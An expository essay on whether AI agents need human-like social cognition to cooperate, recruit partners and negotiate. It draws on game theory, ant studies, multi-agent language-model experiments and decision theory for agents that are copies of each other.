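# Cooperation, recruitment and negotiation in AI agents without human-like social cognition

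## What cooperation, recruitment and negotiation are

Computer science, economics and biology all study cooperation between artificial agents. These agents are machines that pursue goals and can sometimes do better together than alone. The main question is whether a machine must understand minds as people do to find partners, work with them and make deals.

A common view is that cooperation requires human-like social understanding. *CooperBench* (2026), a study of AI programs that write code together, states that human cooperation "relies on social intelligence", meaning the ability to communicate intentions, understand others' goals and negotiate compatible solutions. Its programs did much worse as a team than a single program did with the same total workload. This is consistent with the idea that the programs lacked some social ability, but it doesn't show which one. Many creatures also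 work together with very little understanding of each other. A research team in the National Research Council's *Collective Behavior* (2015) asked whether cooperation needs any cognition at all, and looked for answers among bacteria, algae, ants and robots.

### Agents and their goals

Here, an *agent* is a system that chooses actions according to how well their expected results serve a goal. The *goal* is the outcome or score that the choices work towards. It may come from a designer, a written instruction or a training process, and the agent need not feel anything about it. *Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) adds that an agent is autonomous, meaning that it controls its own internal state and behaviour. Others therefore can't directly make it help them and have to give it a reason to act.

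Some artificial agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with a score. The program acts, receives a number (the reward), and becomes more likely to repeat whatever brought a high number. After many rounds it has a policy, a rule that links each situation to an action. The program doesn't need a description of other agents to learn this way. They can affect its learning as the weather might, as part of the surroundings that determine which actions bring a high reward.

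A *language-model agent* is built around a language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes how designers usually add a role description, a memory, a way of planning, and tools such as web search. The agent's goal is usually stated in plain language. These agents can talk fluently about beliefs and intentions from the start, so when two of them cooperate, it is hard to know whether that talk helped them do so. Bădică and colleagues also report a complaint from researchers who studied groups of agents long before language models that developers mostly tune the models to answer one user and give them little training in dealing with other agents.

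### Two games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
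| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting is therefore always the *best response*, the action that gets an agent the most given what it expects the others to do. But if both players defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated. Game theorists call a situation a *social dilemma* when each participant gains by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everybody does.

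This can happen even when the players' goals don't clash sharply. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks the quality of its part, from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 for picking the lower number (2 each if they tie). From any tie above zero, an agent that goes one lower loses one point of quality but gains two points of bonus. The only stable outcome is for both to pick zero, and typical learning algorithms that follow only their own reward end up there.

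In the other game, carrying a crate worth 10 takes two agents. Each agent that lifts loses 1, and an agent that forages alone instead gets 3. Two lifters who split the crate's value evenly net 4 each, while a lone lifter gets nothing for the 1 it loses.

| | Other lifts | Other forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Lift** | 4, 4 | −1, 3 |
| **Forage** | 3, −1 | 3, 3 |

The 3 from foraging is each agent's *outside option*, what it gets if it takes no part in the joint activity. An agent whose partner is already lifting does better by lifting too, since 4 is more than 3. The risk is that an agent lifts and the other never comes. The crate problem has this risk but lacks the prisoner's dilemma's temptation to abandon a cooperating partner, and a mechanism that deals with one may do nothing about the other.

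Longhorn crazy ants work together to carry food too big for one ant. In *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025) offered the ants either one large piece of food or a pile of crumbs of the same food. At the busiest moment, a median of 130 ants had gathered around the large piece, compared with 7 around the crumbs. There were only ten trials, but the difference is large. Some ants also cleared small beads out of the load's way before it reached them. Fresh scent marks triggered this clearing even in ants that had never encountered the load, and even when there was no load. Fonio and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the individual ant has no internal representation of what the clearing is for.

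### Cooperation and its lookalikes

*Cooperation* means giving something up or taking a risk to make possible a joint result that is better for all participants. *Coordination* is broader and means fitting one's actions to those of others, whether or not anyone gives something up for another. Two robots that each keep left in a corridor are coordinating, though neither gives anything up.

The National Research Council team wanted to discuss only coordination when comparing cells, insects and robots. Coordination concerns how a behaviour happens, which an observer can study directly, while cooperation concerns why it happens. For example, the massed cells of a toxic alga kill larger and larger prey, which looks like pack hunting, but each cell may simply be heading for food. The team's caution is fair, but the "why" can't be left out here, because the puzzle about partners is why an agent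 would accept a disadvantage to help another.

Biologists disagree about what cooperation means. Bronstein and Sridhar (2024), in *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species*, give two of the many definitions in use: acting together towards a shared goal, and behaviour that natural selection favours because it benefits the recipient. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* uses a third, a costly act whose benefit to another exceeds its cost. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma meets this third definition. If the other player cooperates, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating loses 2 and gives the other 3; if the other player defects, the same switch loses 1 and gives 4.

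Three things resemble cooperation without being it.

Accidental mutual benefit is the easiest thing to mistake for cooperation. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) imagine two species of bacteria that each feed on the other's waste. Both gain, but the other's gain is not why either species produces waste. They would call it cooperation if one species came to produce extra waste because this brought back more of the other's. The matching test for an artificial agent is to remove the behaviour's effect on the partner and see whether the behaviour changes.

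An agent can also help out of obedience. A warehouse robot whose software runs the lifting routine at every request helps to carry the crate, but it would do so however much energy lifting took. It doesn't weigh whether to help, so there is no decision for the requester to influence.

In exploitation one side takes the benefit and leaves the cost to the other, like the player who gets 5 while the partner gets 0. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, describe a case from the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. Cells of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* release molecules that scavenge iron, and neighbouring cells can take these up too. Cells that make none but go on using everyone else's outcompete the makers, until over time production disappears. (Bacteria aren't agents in the sense above. Natural selection over many generations stands in for choice, and the distinctions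 carry over well enough.)

### Recruitment and negotiation

*Recruitment* is causing an agent to start contributing to a goal. The recruit need not share the goal or even know what it is, so laying a scent trail and paying a wage both count.

People who build teams of language models already use the word "recruitment". In *EvoTeam* (2026), a model picks candidates from a supplied pool of agents, and a lead agent, the "Chairman", decides which of them to activate. This fits the definition, but recruitment is harder when the candidate has something else to do, like a forager who is sure of 3 elsewhere and could lose 1 at the crate.

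*Negotiation* is exchanging proposals to settle on one of several possible agreements. Jennings and colleagues describe it as a search through a space of possible deals, where each agent would accept some region of that space. At minimum, they say, a negotiating agent must be able to make proposals and indicate whether proposals are acceptable. Bidders in a Dutch auction need even less, because the auctioneer calls out a falling price until somebody takes it, and bidders reject a price by staying silent.

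Negotiation is slow when agents can only accept or reject proposals, because a proposer who hears "no" doesn't learn which way to change the offer. A critique (the price is fine, but the delivery date is too late) or a counter-proposal helps show what to change. Agents can also use arguments, such as threats, promised rewards or appeals, to try to change what the other side will accept. Knowing how the other side thinks seems most useful for these arguments, which many negotiations don't involve.

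An agent does need to know when to walk away. *PieArena* (2026), a test of language-model agents in negotiation, sets this point at the value of the agent's best alternative to a deal, and notes that a party may sensibly refuse an offer that only equals it. An agent can apply this rule knowing only its own payoffs. In the crate example, foraging is worth 3 and lifting subtracts 1 from a carrier's payoff, so a carrier should hold out for a share above 4. Any split of the 10 that gives each carrier more than 4 and less than 6 leaves both better off than foraging.

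A carrier could accept half and then leave without doing its part. A *commitment device* is an arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes it impossible, such as a deposit that the carrier forfeits by leaving.

### What "understanding minds" consists of

Human-like social cognition is a bundle, and its parts can come separately. At least five of them matter for finding and keeping partners.

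*Goal tracking* means registering what outcome another's action is directed at, without attributing any mental state. *Flexible Goal Attribution* quotes a definition by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly, who treat the goal of a set of movements as their function, meaning the outcome they occur in order to bring about. We can say what a tug on a crate is for without attributing thoughts, just as we can say what a heart is for without supposing that it thinks. *Towards a Blueprint for a Social Animal*, which constructs imaginary creatures step by step, begins with ones that can track goals but have no social cognition beyond that.

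*Theory of mind* means attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others and using them to explain or predict behaviour. Children reason in terms of goals before they acquire a theory of mind, according to *When shapes are more than shapes*. Suppose a crate has been moved since yesterday and a partner walks to its old spot. An observer with a theory of mind can explain this by the partner's false belief about where the crate is, an explanation unavailable to an observer that only matches actions to outcomes. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, though. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, describe a limited way to track others' beliefs, including false ones, without representing them as beliefs.

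People have a *shared intention* when they intend to do something together, rather than side by side. Butterfill (2011) points out in *Joint Action and Development* that, on the philosopher Michael Bratman's leading account, shared intention already requires much of the understanding of minds that theory of mind provides.

*Concern for others* means giving weight to another's outcome for its own sake. Economists call a goal with this feature an *other-regarding preference*. Clinical evidence suggests that understanding others does not necessarily bring concern for them. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, describes people with psychopathy as having intact theory of mind but difficulty sharing others' emotions. Researchers have proposed the reverse for autistic people, and *Feeling, caring, knowing* adds that those who get help seeing another's point of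 view appear to show as much concern as anyone else. The claim about autism remains a proposal, and sharing a feeling is not quite the same as caring about the person who has it. Still, the findings on psychopathy give reason to doubt that a machine that learned to understand people would start to care about them as a side effect.

*Sensitivity to norms* means treating some conduct as required or forbidden, and adjusting to that. Following a convention can look much like this from outside. Bădică and colleagues report that groups of language-model agents, often with only a limited memory of recent encounters, settled on shared names for things through interaction alone. Those names are a convention, which an agent can follow because it is convenient, without any notion that it ought to.

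### Primitives

If cooperation doesn't require all of human-like social cognition, something simpler must be enough to support it. A *primitive* is a simple, reusable mechanism that supports cooperation and can be specified without referring to others' thoughts.

*The Cognitive Foundations of Economic Exchange* (Diau, 2025) draws on studies of apes and small children to propose three cognitive foundations for trading favours. Individual recognition is the ability to tell partners apart and remember them. "Reciprocal credence" is an adjustable expectation that a partner will return cooperation. Cost–return sensitivity means giving less when an exchange is repeatedly lopsided. The framework is theoretical, but its parts are concrete enough to program. For example, a machine could store reciprocal credence as one number per partner that goes up when the partner returns a favour and down when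 it doesn't.

Some of the evidence is harder to classify. Diau cites a finding that three-year-olds avoid helping someone who tried and failed to harm another person. The children may be judging what that person meant to do, in which case a score that copied their judgments would no longer be a primitive. Or goal tracking may be enough to explain the finding, since a blow that misses is still directed at something.

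*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) uses "primitive" more loosely, to mean a phase of conversation among language models. Such a phase is reusable, but the models read and answer each other in ordinary language, and they could be doing any amount of reasoning about minds in the process.

Whether something is a primitive depends on its mechanism, regardless of the agent's other abilities. A shopkeeper who gives credit only to customers who paid last time is using a primitive, even if she knows them well.

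## Why predicting others is not enough

An agent could forecast its partners' behaviour perfectly and still never cooperate with them. The argument for this has four premises. First, forecasting what will happen does not give an agent its goals. Second, in a one-shot social dilemma, a self-interested agent defects whatever it expects its partners to do. Third, when partners have to match each other's choices, several different forecasts can each come true. Fourth, forecasting takes a partner's behaviour as given, while recruitment and negotiation aim to change it. There is a serious objection to each premise, and the fourth holds only in a narrower form.

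### A forecast is not a goal

Suppose two agents know for certain that a third will leave its food store at noon to help lift a crate. One uses this to arrive on time and help with the lifting, while the other uses it to raid the store. Their forecasts are identical, and a more precise forecast would make the first agent better at helping and the second better at stealing.

A language model trained only to predict text may still cooperate, because it learns from text written by people, and people often cooperate, even in anonymous one-shot games where selfishness can't hurt their reputation. A model that continues a transcript of such a game may well produce the word "cooperate". If software then carries out the move, the model looks like a counterexample, since it has cooperated although nobody gave it the goal of helping anyone.

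This is correct as a point about behaviour, but the same text is also full of swindlers and hard bargainers, and a good predictor has to be able to continue their lines too. Which character it produces depends on the preceding words. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, asked whether GPT models can act on prompts for altruism, cooperation, competitiveness and selfishness in economic games. The question makes sense only because one network might be able to behave in all four ways. The goals that a pure imitator expresses are therefore those of the character in the text, and in practice whoever writes the prompt picks the character.

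A pure imitator is also probably not an agent in the sense used here, because it doesn't choose "cooperate" for its effects. If the payoffs changed so that cooperating hurt the partner, it would stop cooperating only where the text led it to predict that a person would stop. Developers usually train models further, rewarding answers that people or other programs rate highly, and add instructions. The resulting model may well have goals, but they come partly from the extra training and instructions. Imitation can therefore produce cooperative behaviour, but how cooperative the model is depends on whom it imitates, not on how well it predicts.

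### Defecting whatever the forecast

Defecting is always the best response in the prisoner's dilemma, so predicting the other player's move can't change an agent's choice, only how much it expects to gain by defecting. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating brings 3*p* on average and defecting brings 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. The difference, 1 + *p*, grows with *p*, so an agent expects to gain most by defecting when it is surest that the other player will cooperate.

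The premise covers only one-shot games because predicting a partner's reaction matters a great deal in repeated ones. Real dilemmas tend to repeat, and an agent that defects today may lose its partner's cooperation tomorrow.

A deeper objection applies even to a single round. The calculation used the same *p* for both actions, which assumes that the agent's own choice carries no information about the other's. But if both players run the same program in the same situation, they will choose alike. Each then gets 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they don't, so cooperating is better. An agent that predicts its own actions with the same model it uses for others may detect this kind of link, as the next section discusses. The premise therefore holds only when an agent's choice is no evidence about what its partner will do.

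People who cooperate in anonymous one-shot games don't refute it either. They may have other-regarding preferences, in which case they aren't self-interested in the sense the premise requires.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Forecasts can help in the crate example because the best response depends on what the partner does. If the partner comes with probability *p*, lifting has an expected value of 4*p* − (1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1, while foraging always yields 3. Lifting is therefore at least as good as foraging only if *p* is at least 0.8.

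Suppose two agents each put the chance that the other will lift at 0.5. Each expects 1.5 from lifting and 3 from foraging, so both forage, and each sees that the other didn't lift. If they forecast by counting, and start as if they had already seen one lift and one refusal, their estimates fall to one third after the first round, then to a quarter, and continue towards zero. Their forecasts become more accurate, and everything they see supports their decision to forage. Two agents that start at 0.9 both lift, and their forecasts also become more accurate as they rise towards 1. The pair that lifts earns 4 each per round and the pair that forages earns 3 each, but a test of forecasting skill wouldn't distinguish the two pairs.

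Two agents with different starting estimates can come very close to cooperating and still fail. Suppose one agent starts at 0.9, as if it had seen nine lifts and one refusal, and the other starts at 0.5 as before. The more optimistic agent lifts alone twice. Its estimate falls to 9/11, just above the threshold, and then to 9/12, below it. Meanwhile, the other agent's estimate rises to 3/4. Both estimates are now 0.75, so both agents forage and neither ever lifts again. If the optimistic agent's estimate had fallen more slowly, it would have kept lifting long enough for the other to join in.

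Agents needn't be so passive. One of them could lift deliberately to show that it can be relied on, but it would then be acting to change its partner's forecast, which is already a simple kind of recruitment. A patient agent might well do this. Each time it lifts alone, it ends up 4 worse off than if it had foraged (a loss of 1 instead of a gain of 3). If the partner then joins in, each round of joint lifting brings 1 more than foraging did, so four rounds make up for a single attempt.

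The same trap exists when an outsider makes the forecasts. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami et al., 2025) studies performative prediction, where predictions change what they predict, in a social dilemma. Every player has some money, and cooperating costs part of it. If too few players cooperate, everyone risks losing all their money. The players see a public forecast of who will cooperate, believe it, and do whatever pays best. With these payoffs, a player gains by cooperating only if the group would otherwise be exactly one cooperator short. After each round, the forecaster makes the natural update and predicts that everyone will repeat what they just did.

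Suppose a group of 100 players needs 50 of them to cooperate. If the first forecast is 70 cooperators, each player sees that the group will succeed without its help, so nobody cooperates. If the forecast is 30, one more cooperator wouldn't be enough, so again nobody cooperates. In both cases the next forecast is zero, and cooperation stays there. Cooperation continues only if the first forecast is exactly 50. Góis and colleagues prove that when the first forecast is random and all players belong to one group, the probability that cooperation settles at zero within two steps approaches 1 as the group grows.

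The forecast of 50 would have been just as accurate as the forecast of zero, so accuracy is only sometimes at odds with the group's welfare. One example where it is has three players in a row, where each player's group is itself and its neighbours, and two thirds of a group must cooperate for it to succeed. If both end players cooperate, the middle player's group succeeds without its help, so the middle player prefers to defect. But each end player needs the middle one to cooperate, so the only forecast that comes true is that all three defect.

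The theorem assumes complete trust and yes-or-no forecasts. Góis and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in simulations of 20 players on a network, where players lost trust in a forecaster when its forecasts were wrong. A neural network trained for accuracy still led to very low cooperation, unless only 20 or 30 per cent of players needed to cooperate. A second neural network, trained for the players' welfare, left them better off but forecast less accurately. Its training used the players' exact decision rule, which few real forecasters have.

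### Agreement without cooperation

Language-model agents can come to match one another without being told to, which might seem to solve the problem that partners must match. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2026) tested groups of up to 1,000 agents. Each agent supported one of two meaningless options, labelled with letters such as "k" and "z", and the group began evenly split. One agent at a time received a list of all the others, under random names, with the letter each supported, and had to reply with its own choice. Many groups became unanimous, even though the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree.

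The pattern fits a short formula. Let *m* be the margin, meaning the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. The probability that an agent picks the first option is then

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", is a number that measures how strongly a model follows the majority. With a 60–40 split (*m* = 0.2), a model with β = 0 tosses a coin, one with β = 1 joins the majority about 60% of the time, and one with β = 3.5 does so about 80% of the time. The same equation describes atoms lining up in a magnet. Of the ten models whose curves De Marzo and colleagues compared, all released in 2023 or 2024, only GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to fit it well.

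Larger groups need a stronger pull to reach full agreement in a reasonable time. β has to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models β falls as the list gets longer, so each has a size beyond which its groups stop agreeing. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tried.

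*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) suggests that these limits reflect perception rather than social ability. In its reanalysis, models identified a strong majority (75–25) perfectly at every group size, and their accuracy fell as the list grew only when the majority was narrow. De Marzo and colleagues, who compare the limits with the size of human social groups, had found no major differences between models or list lengths on simple counting tasks, and concluded that the social framing of the prompt mattered. The dispute is unresolved, but neither explanation requires an agent to predict what any other agent will do next.

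By the definitions used here, the result is coordination, because no agent gave anything up or had an outside option to forgo. De Marzo made a similar distinction in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026), where he told the journalist Esra Öz that the results show that "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that the agents can already work together on complex tasks. Agents may also agree on an outcome that does not suit them. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that interaction among language models can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones, or even overturn the models' individual preferences. In the crate example, a majority-follower that joined a camp of foragers would forage too, and would help keep the camp at the worse outcome.

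### Changing what the partner does

The agents in the crate example only estimated what their partner would do, as they might estimate the chance of rain. But an agent can also influence what its partner does. Suppose the first agent promises to pay the second 4 if the second lifts and the first fails to come. For the second agent, lifting now brings 4 if the first comes and 3 if it doesn't (the loss of 1 plus the payment of 4). Foraging brings 3. Lifting is therefore never worse than foraging, and it is better if there is any chance that the first agent comes. Without the promise, that chance had to be above 0.8.

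The first agent need not end up paying anything. If its partner lifts, it gets 4 by turning up and −1 by staying away (3 from foraging minus the payment of 4). It does need a way to make the promise binding, such as a deposit. The promise works by making *p* matter less, so a better estimate of *p* would never have produced this solution.

The best objection is that a capable forecaster can recruit by making conditional forecasts. It can estimate how likely the partner is to come if offered a guarantee, half the food, or nothing, and then make the offer with the best expected result. This seems right, and it narrows the premise to the claim that an agent can't recruit with forecasts that hold the partner's conduct fixed, as the counting agents' forecasts did. Conditional forecasting is harder because the agent must think of the offers itself and estimate responses to offers that perhaps nobody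 has ever made. It is harder still if the partner is equally capable, since the partner's answer will depend on what it predicts the first agent will do next.

### Can two agents learn to predict each other?

Each agent is then modelling an agent that is modelling it, and the chain has no natural end. Economists have studied whether players can avoid working through the whole chain by learning from repeated play.

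Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players can learn to predict one another under certain conditions. The players repeat a game forever, and each knows its own payoffs, plays a best response to its beliefs about the others, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence. The demanding condition is the "grain of truth", which requires each player's starting beliefs to give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. The players' forecasts of future play then become accurate, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

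Two players can meet all of Kalai and Lehrer's conditions and predict each other perfectly, yet never cooperate, because defecting in every round is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. So is foraging in every round in the crate example.

It's also unclear where the grain of truth would come from. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) considers players whose beliefs cover a broad range of ordinary strategies, without any bias towards a particular outcome. One example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they don't. Suppose each player thinks that the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a coin every time. A player can learn to predict any of these. But once it has learned that its opponent always shows heads, it should exploit this, and "watch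 first, then exploit" isn't one of the three strategies. If both players reason this way, each ends up using a strategy that the other had ruled out. Adding more sophisticated strategies to the list doesn't help, because the best response to the longer list is again a strategy that isn't on it.

The theorem covers two-player games in which neither player has an action that is never worse than its alternatives. This excludes the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is never worse than cooperating. The theorem applies to the crate example if the agents care little enough about later rounds, and to matching pennies and several other games however patient the players are. Nachbar concludes that caution and good reasoning can't guarantee that learning succeeds, but not that it will fail or is even likely to.

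*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that learning is possible in many coordination games under a weaker requirement than Nachbar's, though matching pennies remains a problem. Nachbar required players to be able to learn any behaviour in the permitted range, including that of an opponent who harms itself to thwart them. Norman requires only that they be able to learn sensible play, because a sensible opponent wouldn't harm itself that way.

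*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes a game in which at least one rational player keeps forecasting badly. The game is matching pennies, played for treats such as ice cream and chips instead of money, and neither player knows how much the other likes each treat. If A can tell that B will show tails, A has one best reply. If B also forecasts well, B will foresee that reply and switch to heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. Both players can forecast well only if they randomize. But a rational player randomizes only when its forecast makes heads and tails worth exactly the same to it, and with arbitrary tastes the chance of an exact tie is zero.

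Foster and Young prove this for perfectly rational players with any degree of patience and any method of learning, as long as the players learn only from each other's observable actions. The proof therefore doesn't cover players who can learn about each other in other ways, such as by reading each other's programs. The main theorem is about games that are very close to zero-sum (one side's gain is nearly the other's loss) and in which every equilibrium requires randomizing. Such games offer little room for cooperation. An outside observer may still find regularities in them, such as how often each side shows heads in the long run.

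Computer scientists have since found a theoretical way out of the regress. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. They used a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will do, even if the program uses the same device. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) shows that ordinary computation can approximate the solution as closely as one likes. This is progress on whether agents can predict each other, but it doesn't settle which equilibrium they will reach, and they could still end up in mutual defection.

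### What forecasting contributes

Prediction still matters. A self-interested agent in the crate example won't lift until its forecast reaches 0.8, so one that wrongly expects to be left alone will turn down a partner who would have come. Errors like this seem to matter when people deal with machines. *Predicting the Machine* reports two experiments, the first with 794 people playing a repeated public goods game. Each player decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone, and each does better by letting the others pay. Players responded less to cooperative norms when the other players were AI systems than when they were people. They also made larger errors in predicting what the AI players would do, and these errors tended to go in the same direction.

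In the first experiment, poor forecasts and weaker cooperation occurred together, which doesn't establish that one caused the other. The second, with 314 people, comes closer to showing causation. Describing the AI as something with intentions rather than as a mechanism substantially reduced the forecasting errors and narrowed the difference in cooperation between AI and human players. The description changed what people expected at the start but not how they learned from results afterwards. In a game like the crate example, starting expectations can determine the outcome. But the description may also have made the AI seem more like a person to whom one owes something, in which case better forecasts weren't the only reason the difference narrowed.

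Other experiments suggest that the link between forecasts and cooperation is weak. In *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) also used a repeated public goods game, with three people in each group of four, and concluded that a player's behaviour drives cooperation, not whether it is a human or an AI. Welsch and Villa let some players use AI assistance in the Trust Game and the prisoner's dilemma. Players without it saw their assisted partners as colder and more competitive, and in the Trust Game they predicted less cooperation from them, but overall cooperation rates didn't change significantly.

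## When prediction does lead to cooperation

Prediction sometimes leads self-interested agents to cooperate. In theory, this can happen when an agent expects its partner to make the same choice it makes, or when two programs can read each other's code before they act. In a 2026 experiment, it also happened when learning agents had to work out during a game what kind of partner they had. These cases may be counterexamples to the four-premise argument that forecasting isn't enough, depending on what each one adds to the forecast.

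### Partners that choose alike

Suppose two players of the prisoner's dilemma are so alike that, whatever one does, the other does the same with probability *q*. A player who cooperates gets 3 if the other matches and 0 if not, which averages 3*q*. A player who defects gets 1 if the other matches and 5 if not, which averages *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is better when 3*q* > 5 − 4*q*, or *q* > 5/7 (about 71%).

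This calculation follows *evidential decision theory*, which rates an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it. The result depends on how much a player's own choice changes the forecast of what the partner will do, and with a reliable partner it may not change the forecast at all. If a partner cooperates 90% of the time regardless of the player's choice, the expected payoff is 2.7 for cooperating and 4.6 for defecting. A partner who matches the player's choice 75% of the time is harder to predict, but the expected payoff is then 2.25 for cooperating and only 2 for defecting.

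*Causal decision theory* rates an action by what it causes, and its defenders reject the calculation. The players choose separately, so neither can affect the other's move, and defecting gives a player the better result whatever the other does. Because the players are similar, one's choice is evidence of the other's but doesn't cause it. If a gene gave people both a taste for chewing gum and a throat disease, and the gum itself were harmless, chewing gum would be a sign of having the gene, but quitting wouldn't prevent the disease. Causal theorists think that cooperating because one's partner is similar is the same mistake as giving up gum to avoid the disease.

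One objection to causal reasoning is that two identical causal reasoners get 1 each, while two identical evidential reasoners get 3 each. Causal theorists answer that the evidential reasoners did better only because they had better partners, and that either could have got 5 by defecting against its partner. But exact copies never get that 5, because if one defects, so does the other. The two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining a different choice, and the payoffs can't settle that. For an artificial agent, this is partly a design decision, because its developers can choose how it evaluates actions.

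Resemblance can also lead to cooperation in the crate example, where two agents that doubt each other both keep foraging. If they know that they are exact copies and reason evidentially, each compares the 4 it gets from lifting together with the 3 it gets from foraging separately. Both then lift in the first round, even with no record of past help.

### Agents that predict themselves

In practice, an agent has to learn the value of *q*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that learn how their own choices relate to other agents' choices. A standard learning agent has hypotheses about its surroundings, but those hypotheses don't explain its own actions. The agents in this theory are "embedded", meaning that each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. They therefore predict their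 own actions as well as what they will observe, and they learn from both.

To evaluate an action, such an agent first updates its beliefs as if it had already taken it:

*w*(λ | *h*, *a*) ∝ *w*(λ | *h*) · λ(*a* | *h*)

Here λ is one hypothesis about the universe, *h* is the history so far, *a* is the action, and *w* is the weight the agent gives the hypothesis. Hypotheses under which the agent was likely to take this action gain weight. The agent then uses the new weights to predict what its partner will do, and picks the action with the best expected result. No hypothesis needs to include an effect of the agent's move on its partner's simultaneous move. The two moves are linked only because the agent is unsure which universe it is in, and its own action is evidence about which one.

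In one of their examples, two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round, so neither fears retaliation. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Each agent initially assigns probability α to its partner running the same policy as itself, and the remaining probability to the partner's policy being a separate random draw from the same pool. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it believes its partner is more likely than not to be a copy.

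The agents are copies but don't know it. Suppose α is 0.1, so both begin by defecting. Let *m* be the probability that a policy from the pool would have defected in every round so far. The probability that both agents have always defected is *m* if they are copies, because they share one policy, and *m*² if they are separate. Each agent's belief that its partner is a copy is therefore α / (α + (1 − α)*m*), which grows as *m* shrinks. If *m* halves each round, the belief rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%. The agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round onwards.

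But *m* can't halve forever, because the pool includes policies that never stop defecting. If a fifth of the pool would defect forever against a defector, the belief can never exceed 36% and the agents never cooperate. Their forecasts become accurate in both cases, but whether they cooperate depends on the starting value of α.

Meulemans and colleagues see a good reason to start with a high value. The description of a universe with two copies of one agent is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity, so a learner that favours simple explanations will favour copies. Real AI agents are also often similar, since many share a base model, but experiments are needed to show whether they cooperate with their copies.

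The theory's guarantees depend on the "grain of truth" that Kalai and Lehrer required of players' beliefs about one another. This condition is harder to meet here because the agent must give some probability to the actual universe, which includes the agent itself, and the agent's behaviour depends on those beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues construct classes of hypotheses large enough to meet it, using reflective oracles and a new device with a similar purpose. An agent with such beliefs comes to predict both itself and its partners accurately.

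In repeated games where everyone sees everyone's moves, play then approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. An agent may believe that its own action is evidence about what others are doing. In the stricter *embedded equilibrium*, all agents also use the same method to judge what would follow from actions they don't take. Mutual cooperation between copies can meet both definitions. It is never a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because the definition of Nash equilibrium treats the partner's move as fixed when a player considers switching.

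The weak point is what the agents believe about actions they never take. An agent that always cooperates doesn't find out what would have happened if it had defected. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in a more general setting, where agents also have to learn what their rewards are, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent may follow a terrible policy because it is convinced that any change would be a disaster, and so never test that belief. The equilibrium concept can therefore explain why cooperation lasts, but it can't predict that cooperation will arise.

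A false belief can also lead an agent to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary agent, with no hypotheses about itself, that ends up cooperating with its twin if it initially gives enough weight to the idea that its surroundings copy its moves. This belief is false because the agent's move doesn't cause the twin's, but the two moves always match, so nothing exposes the error. This suggests that cooperation depends on the agent believing the two choices are linked, however it came to believe this.

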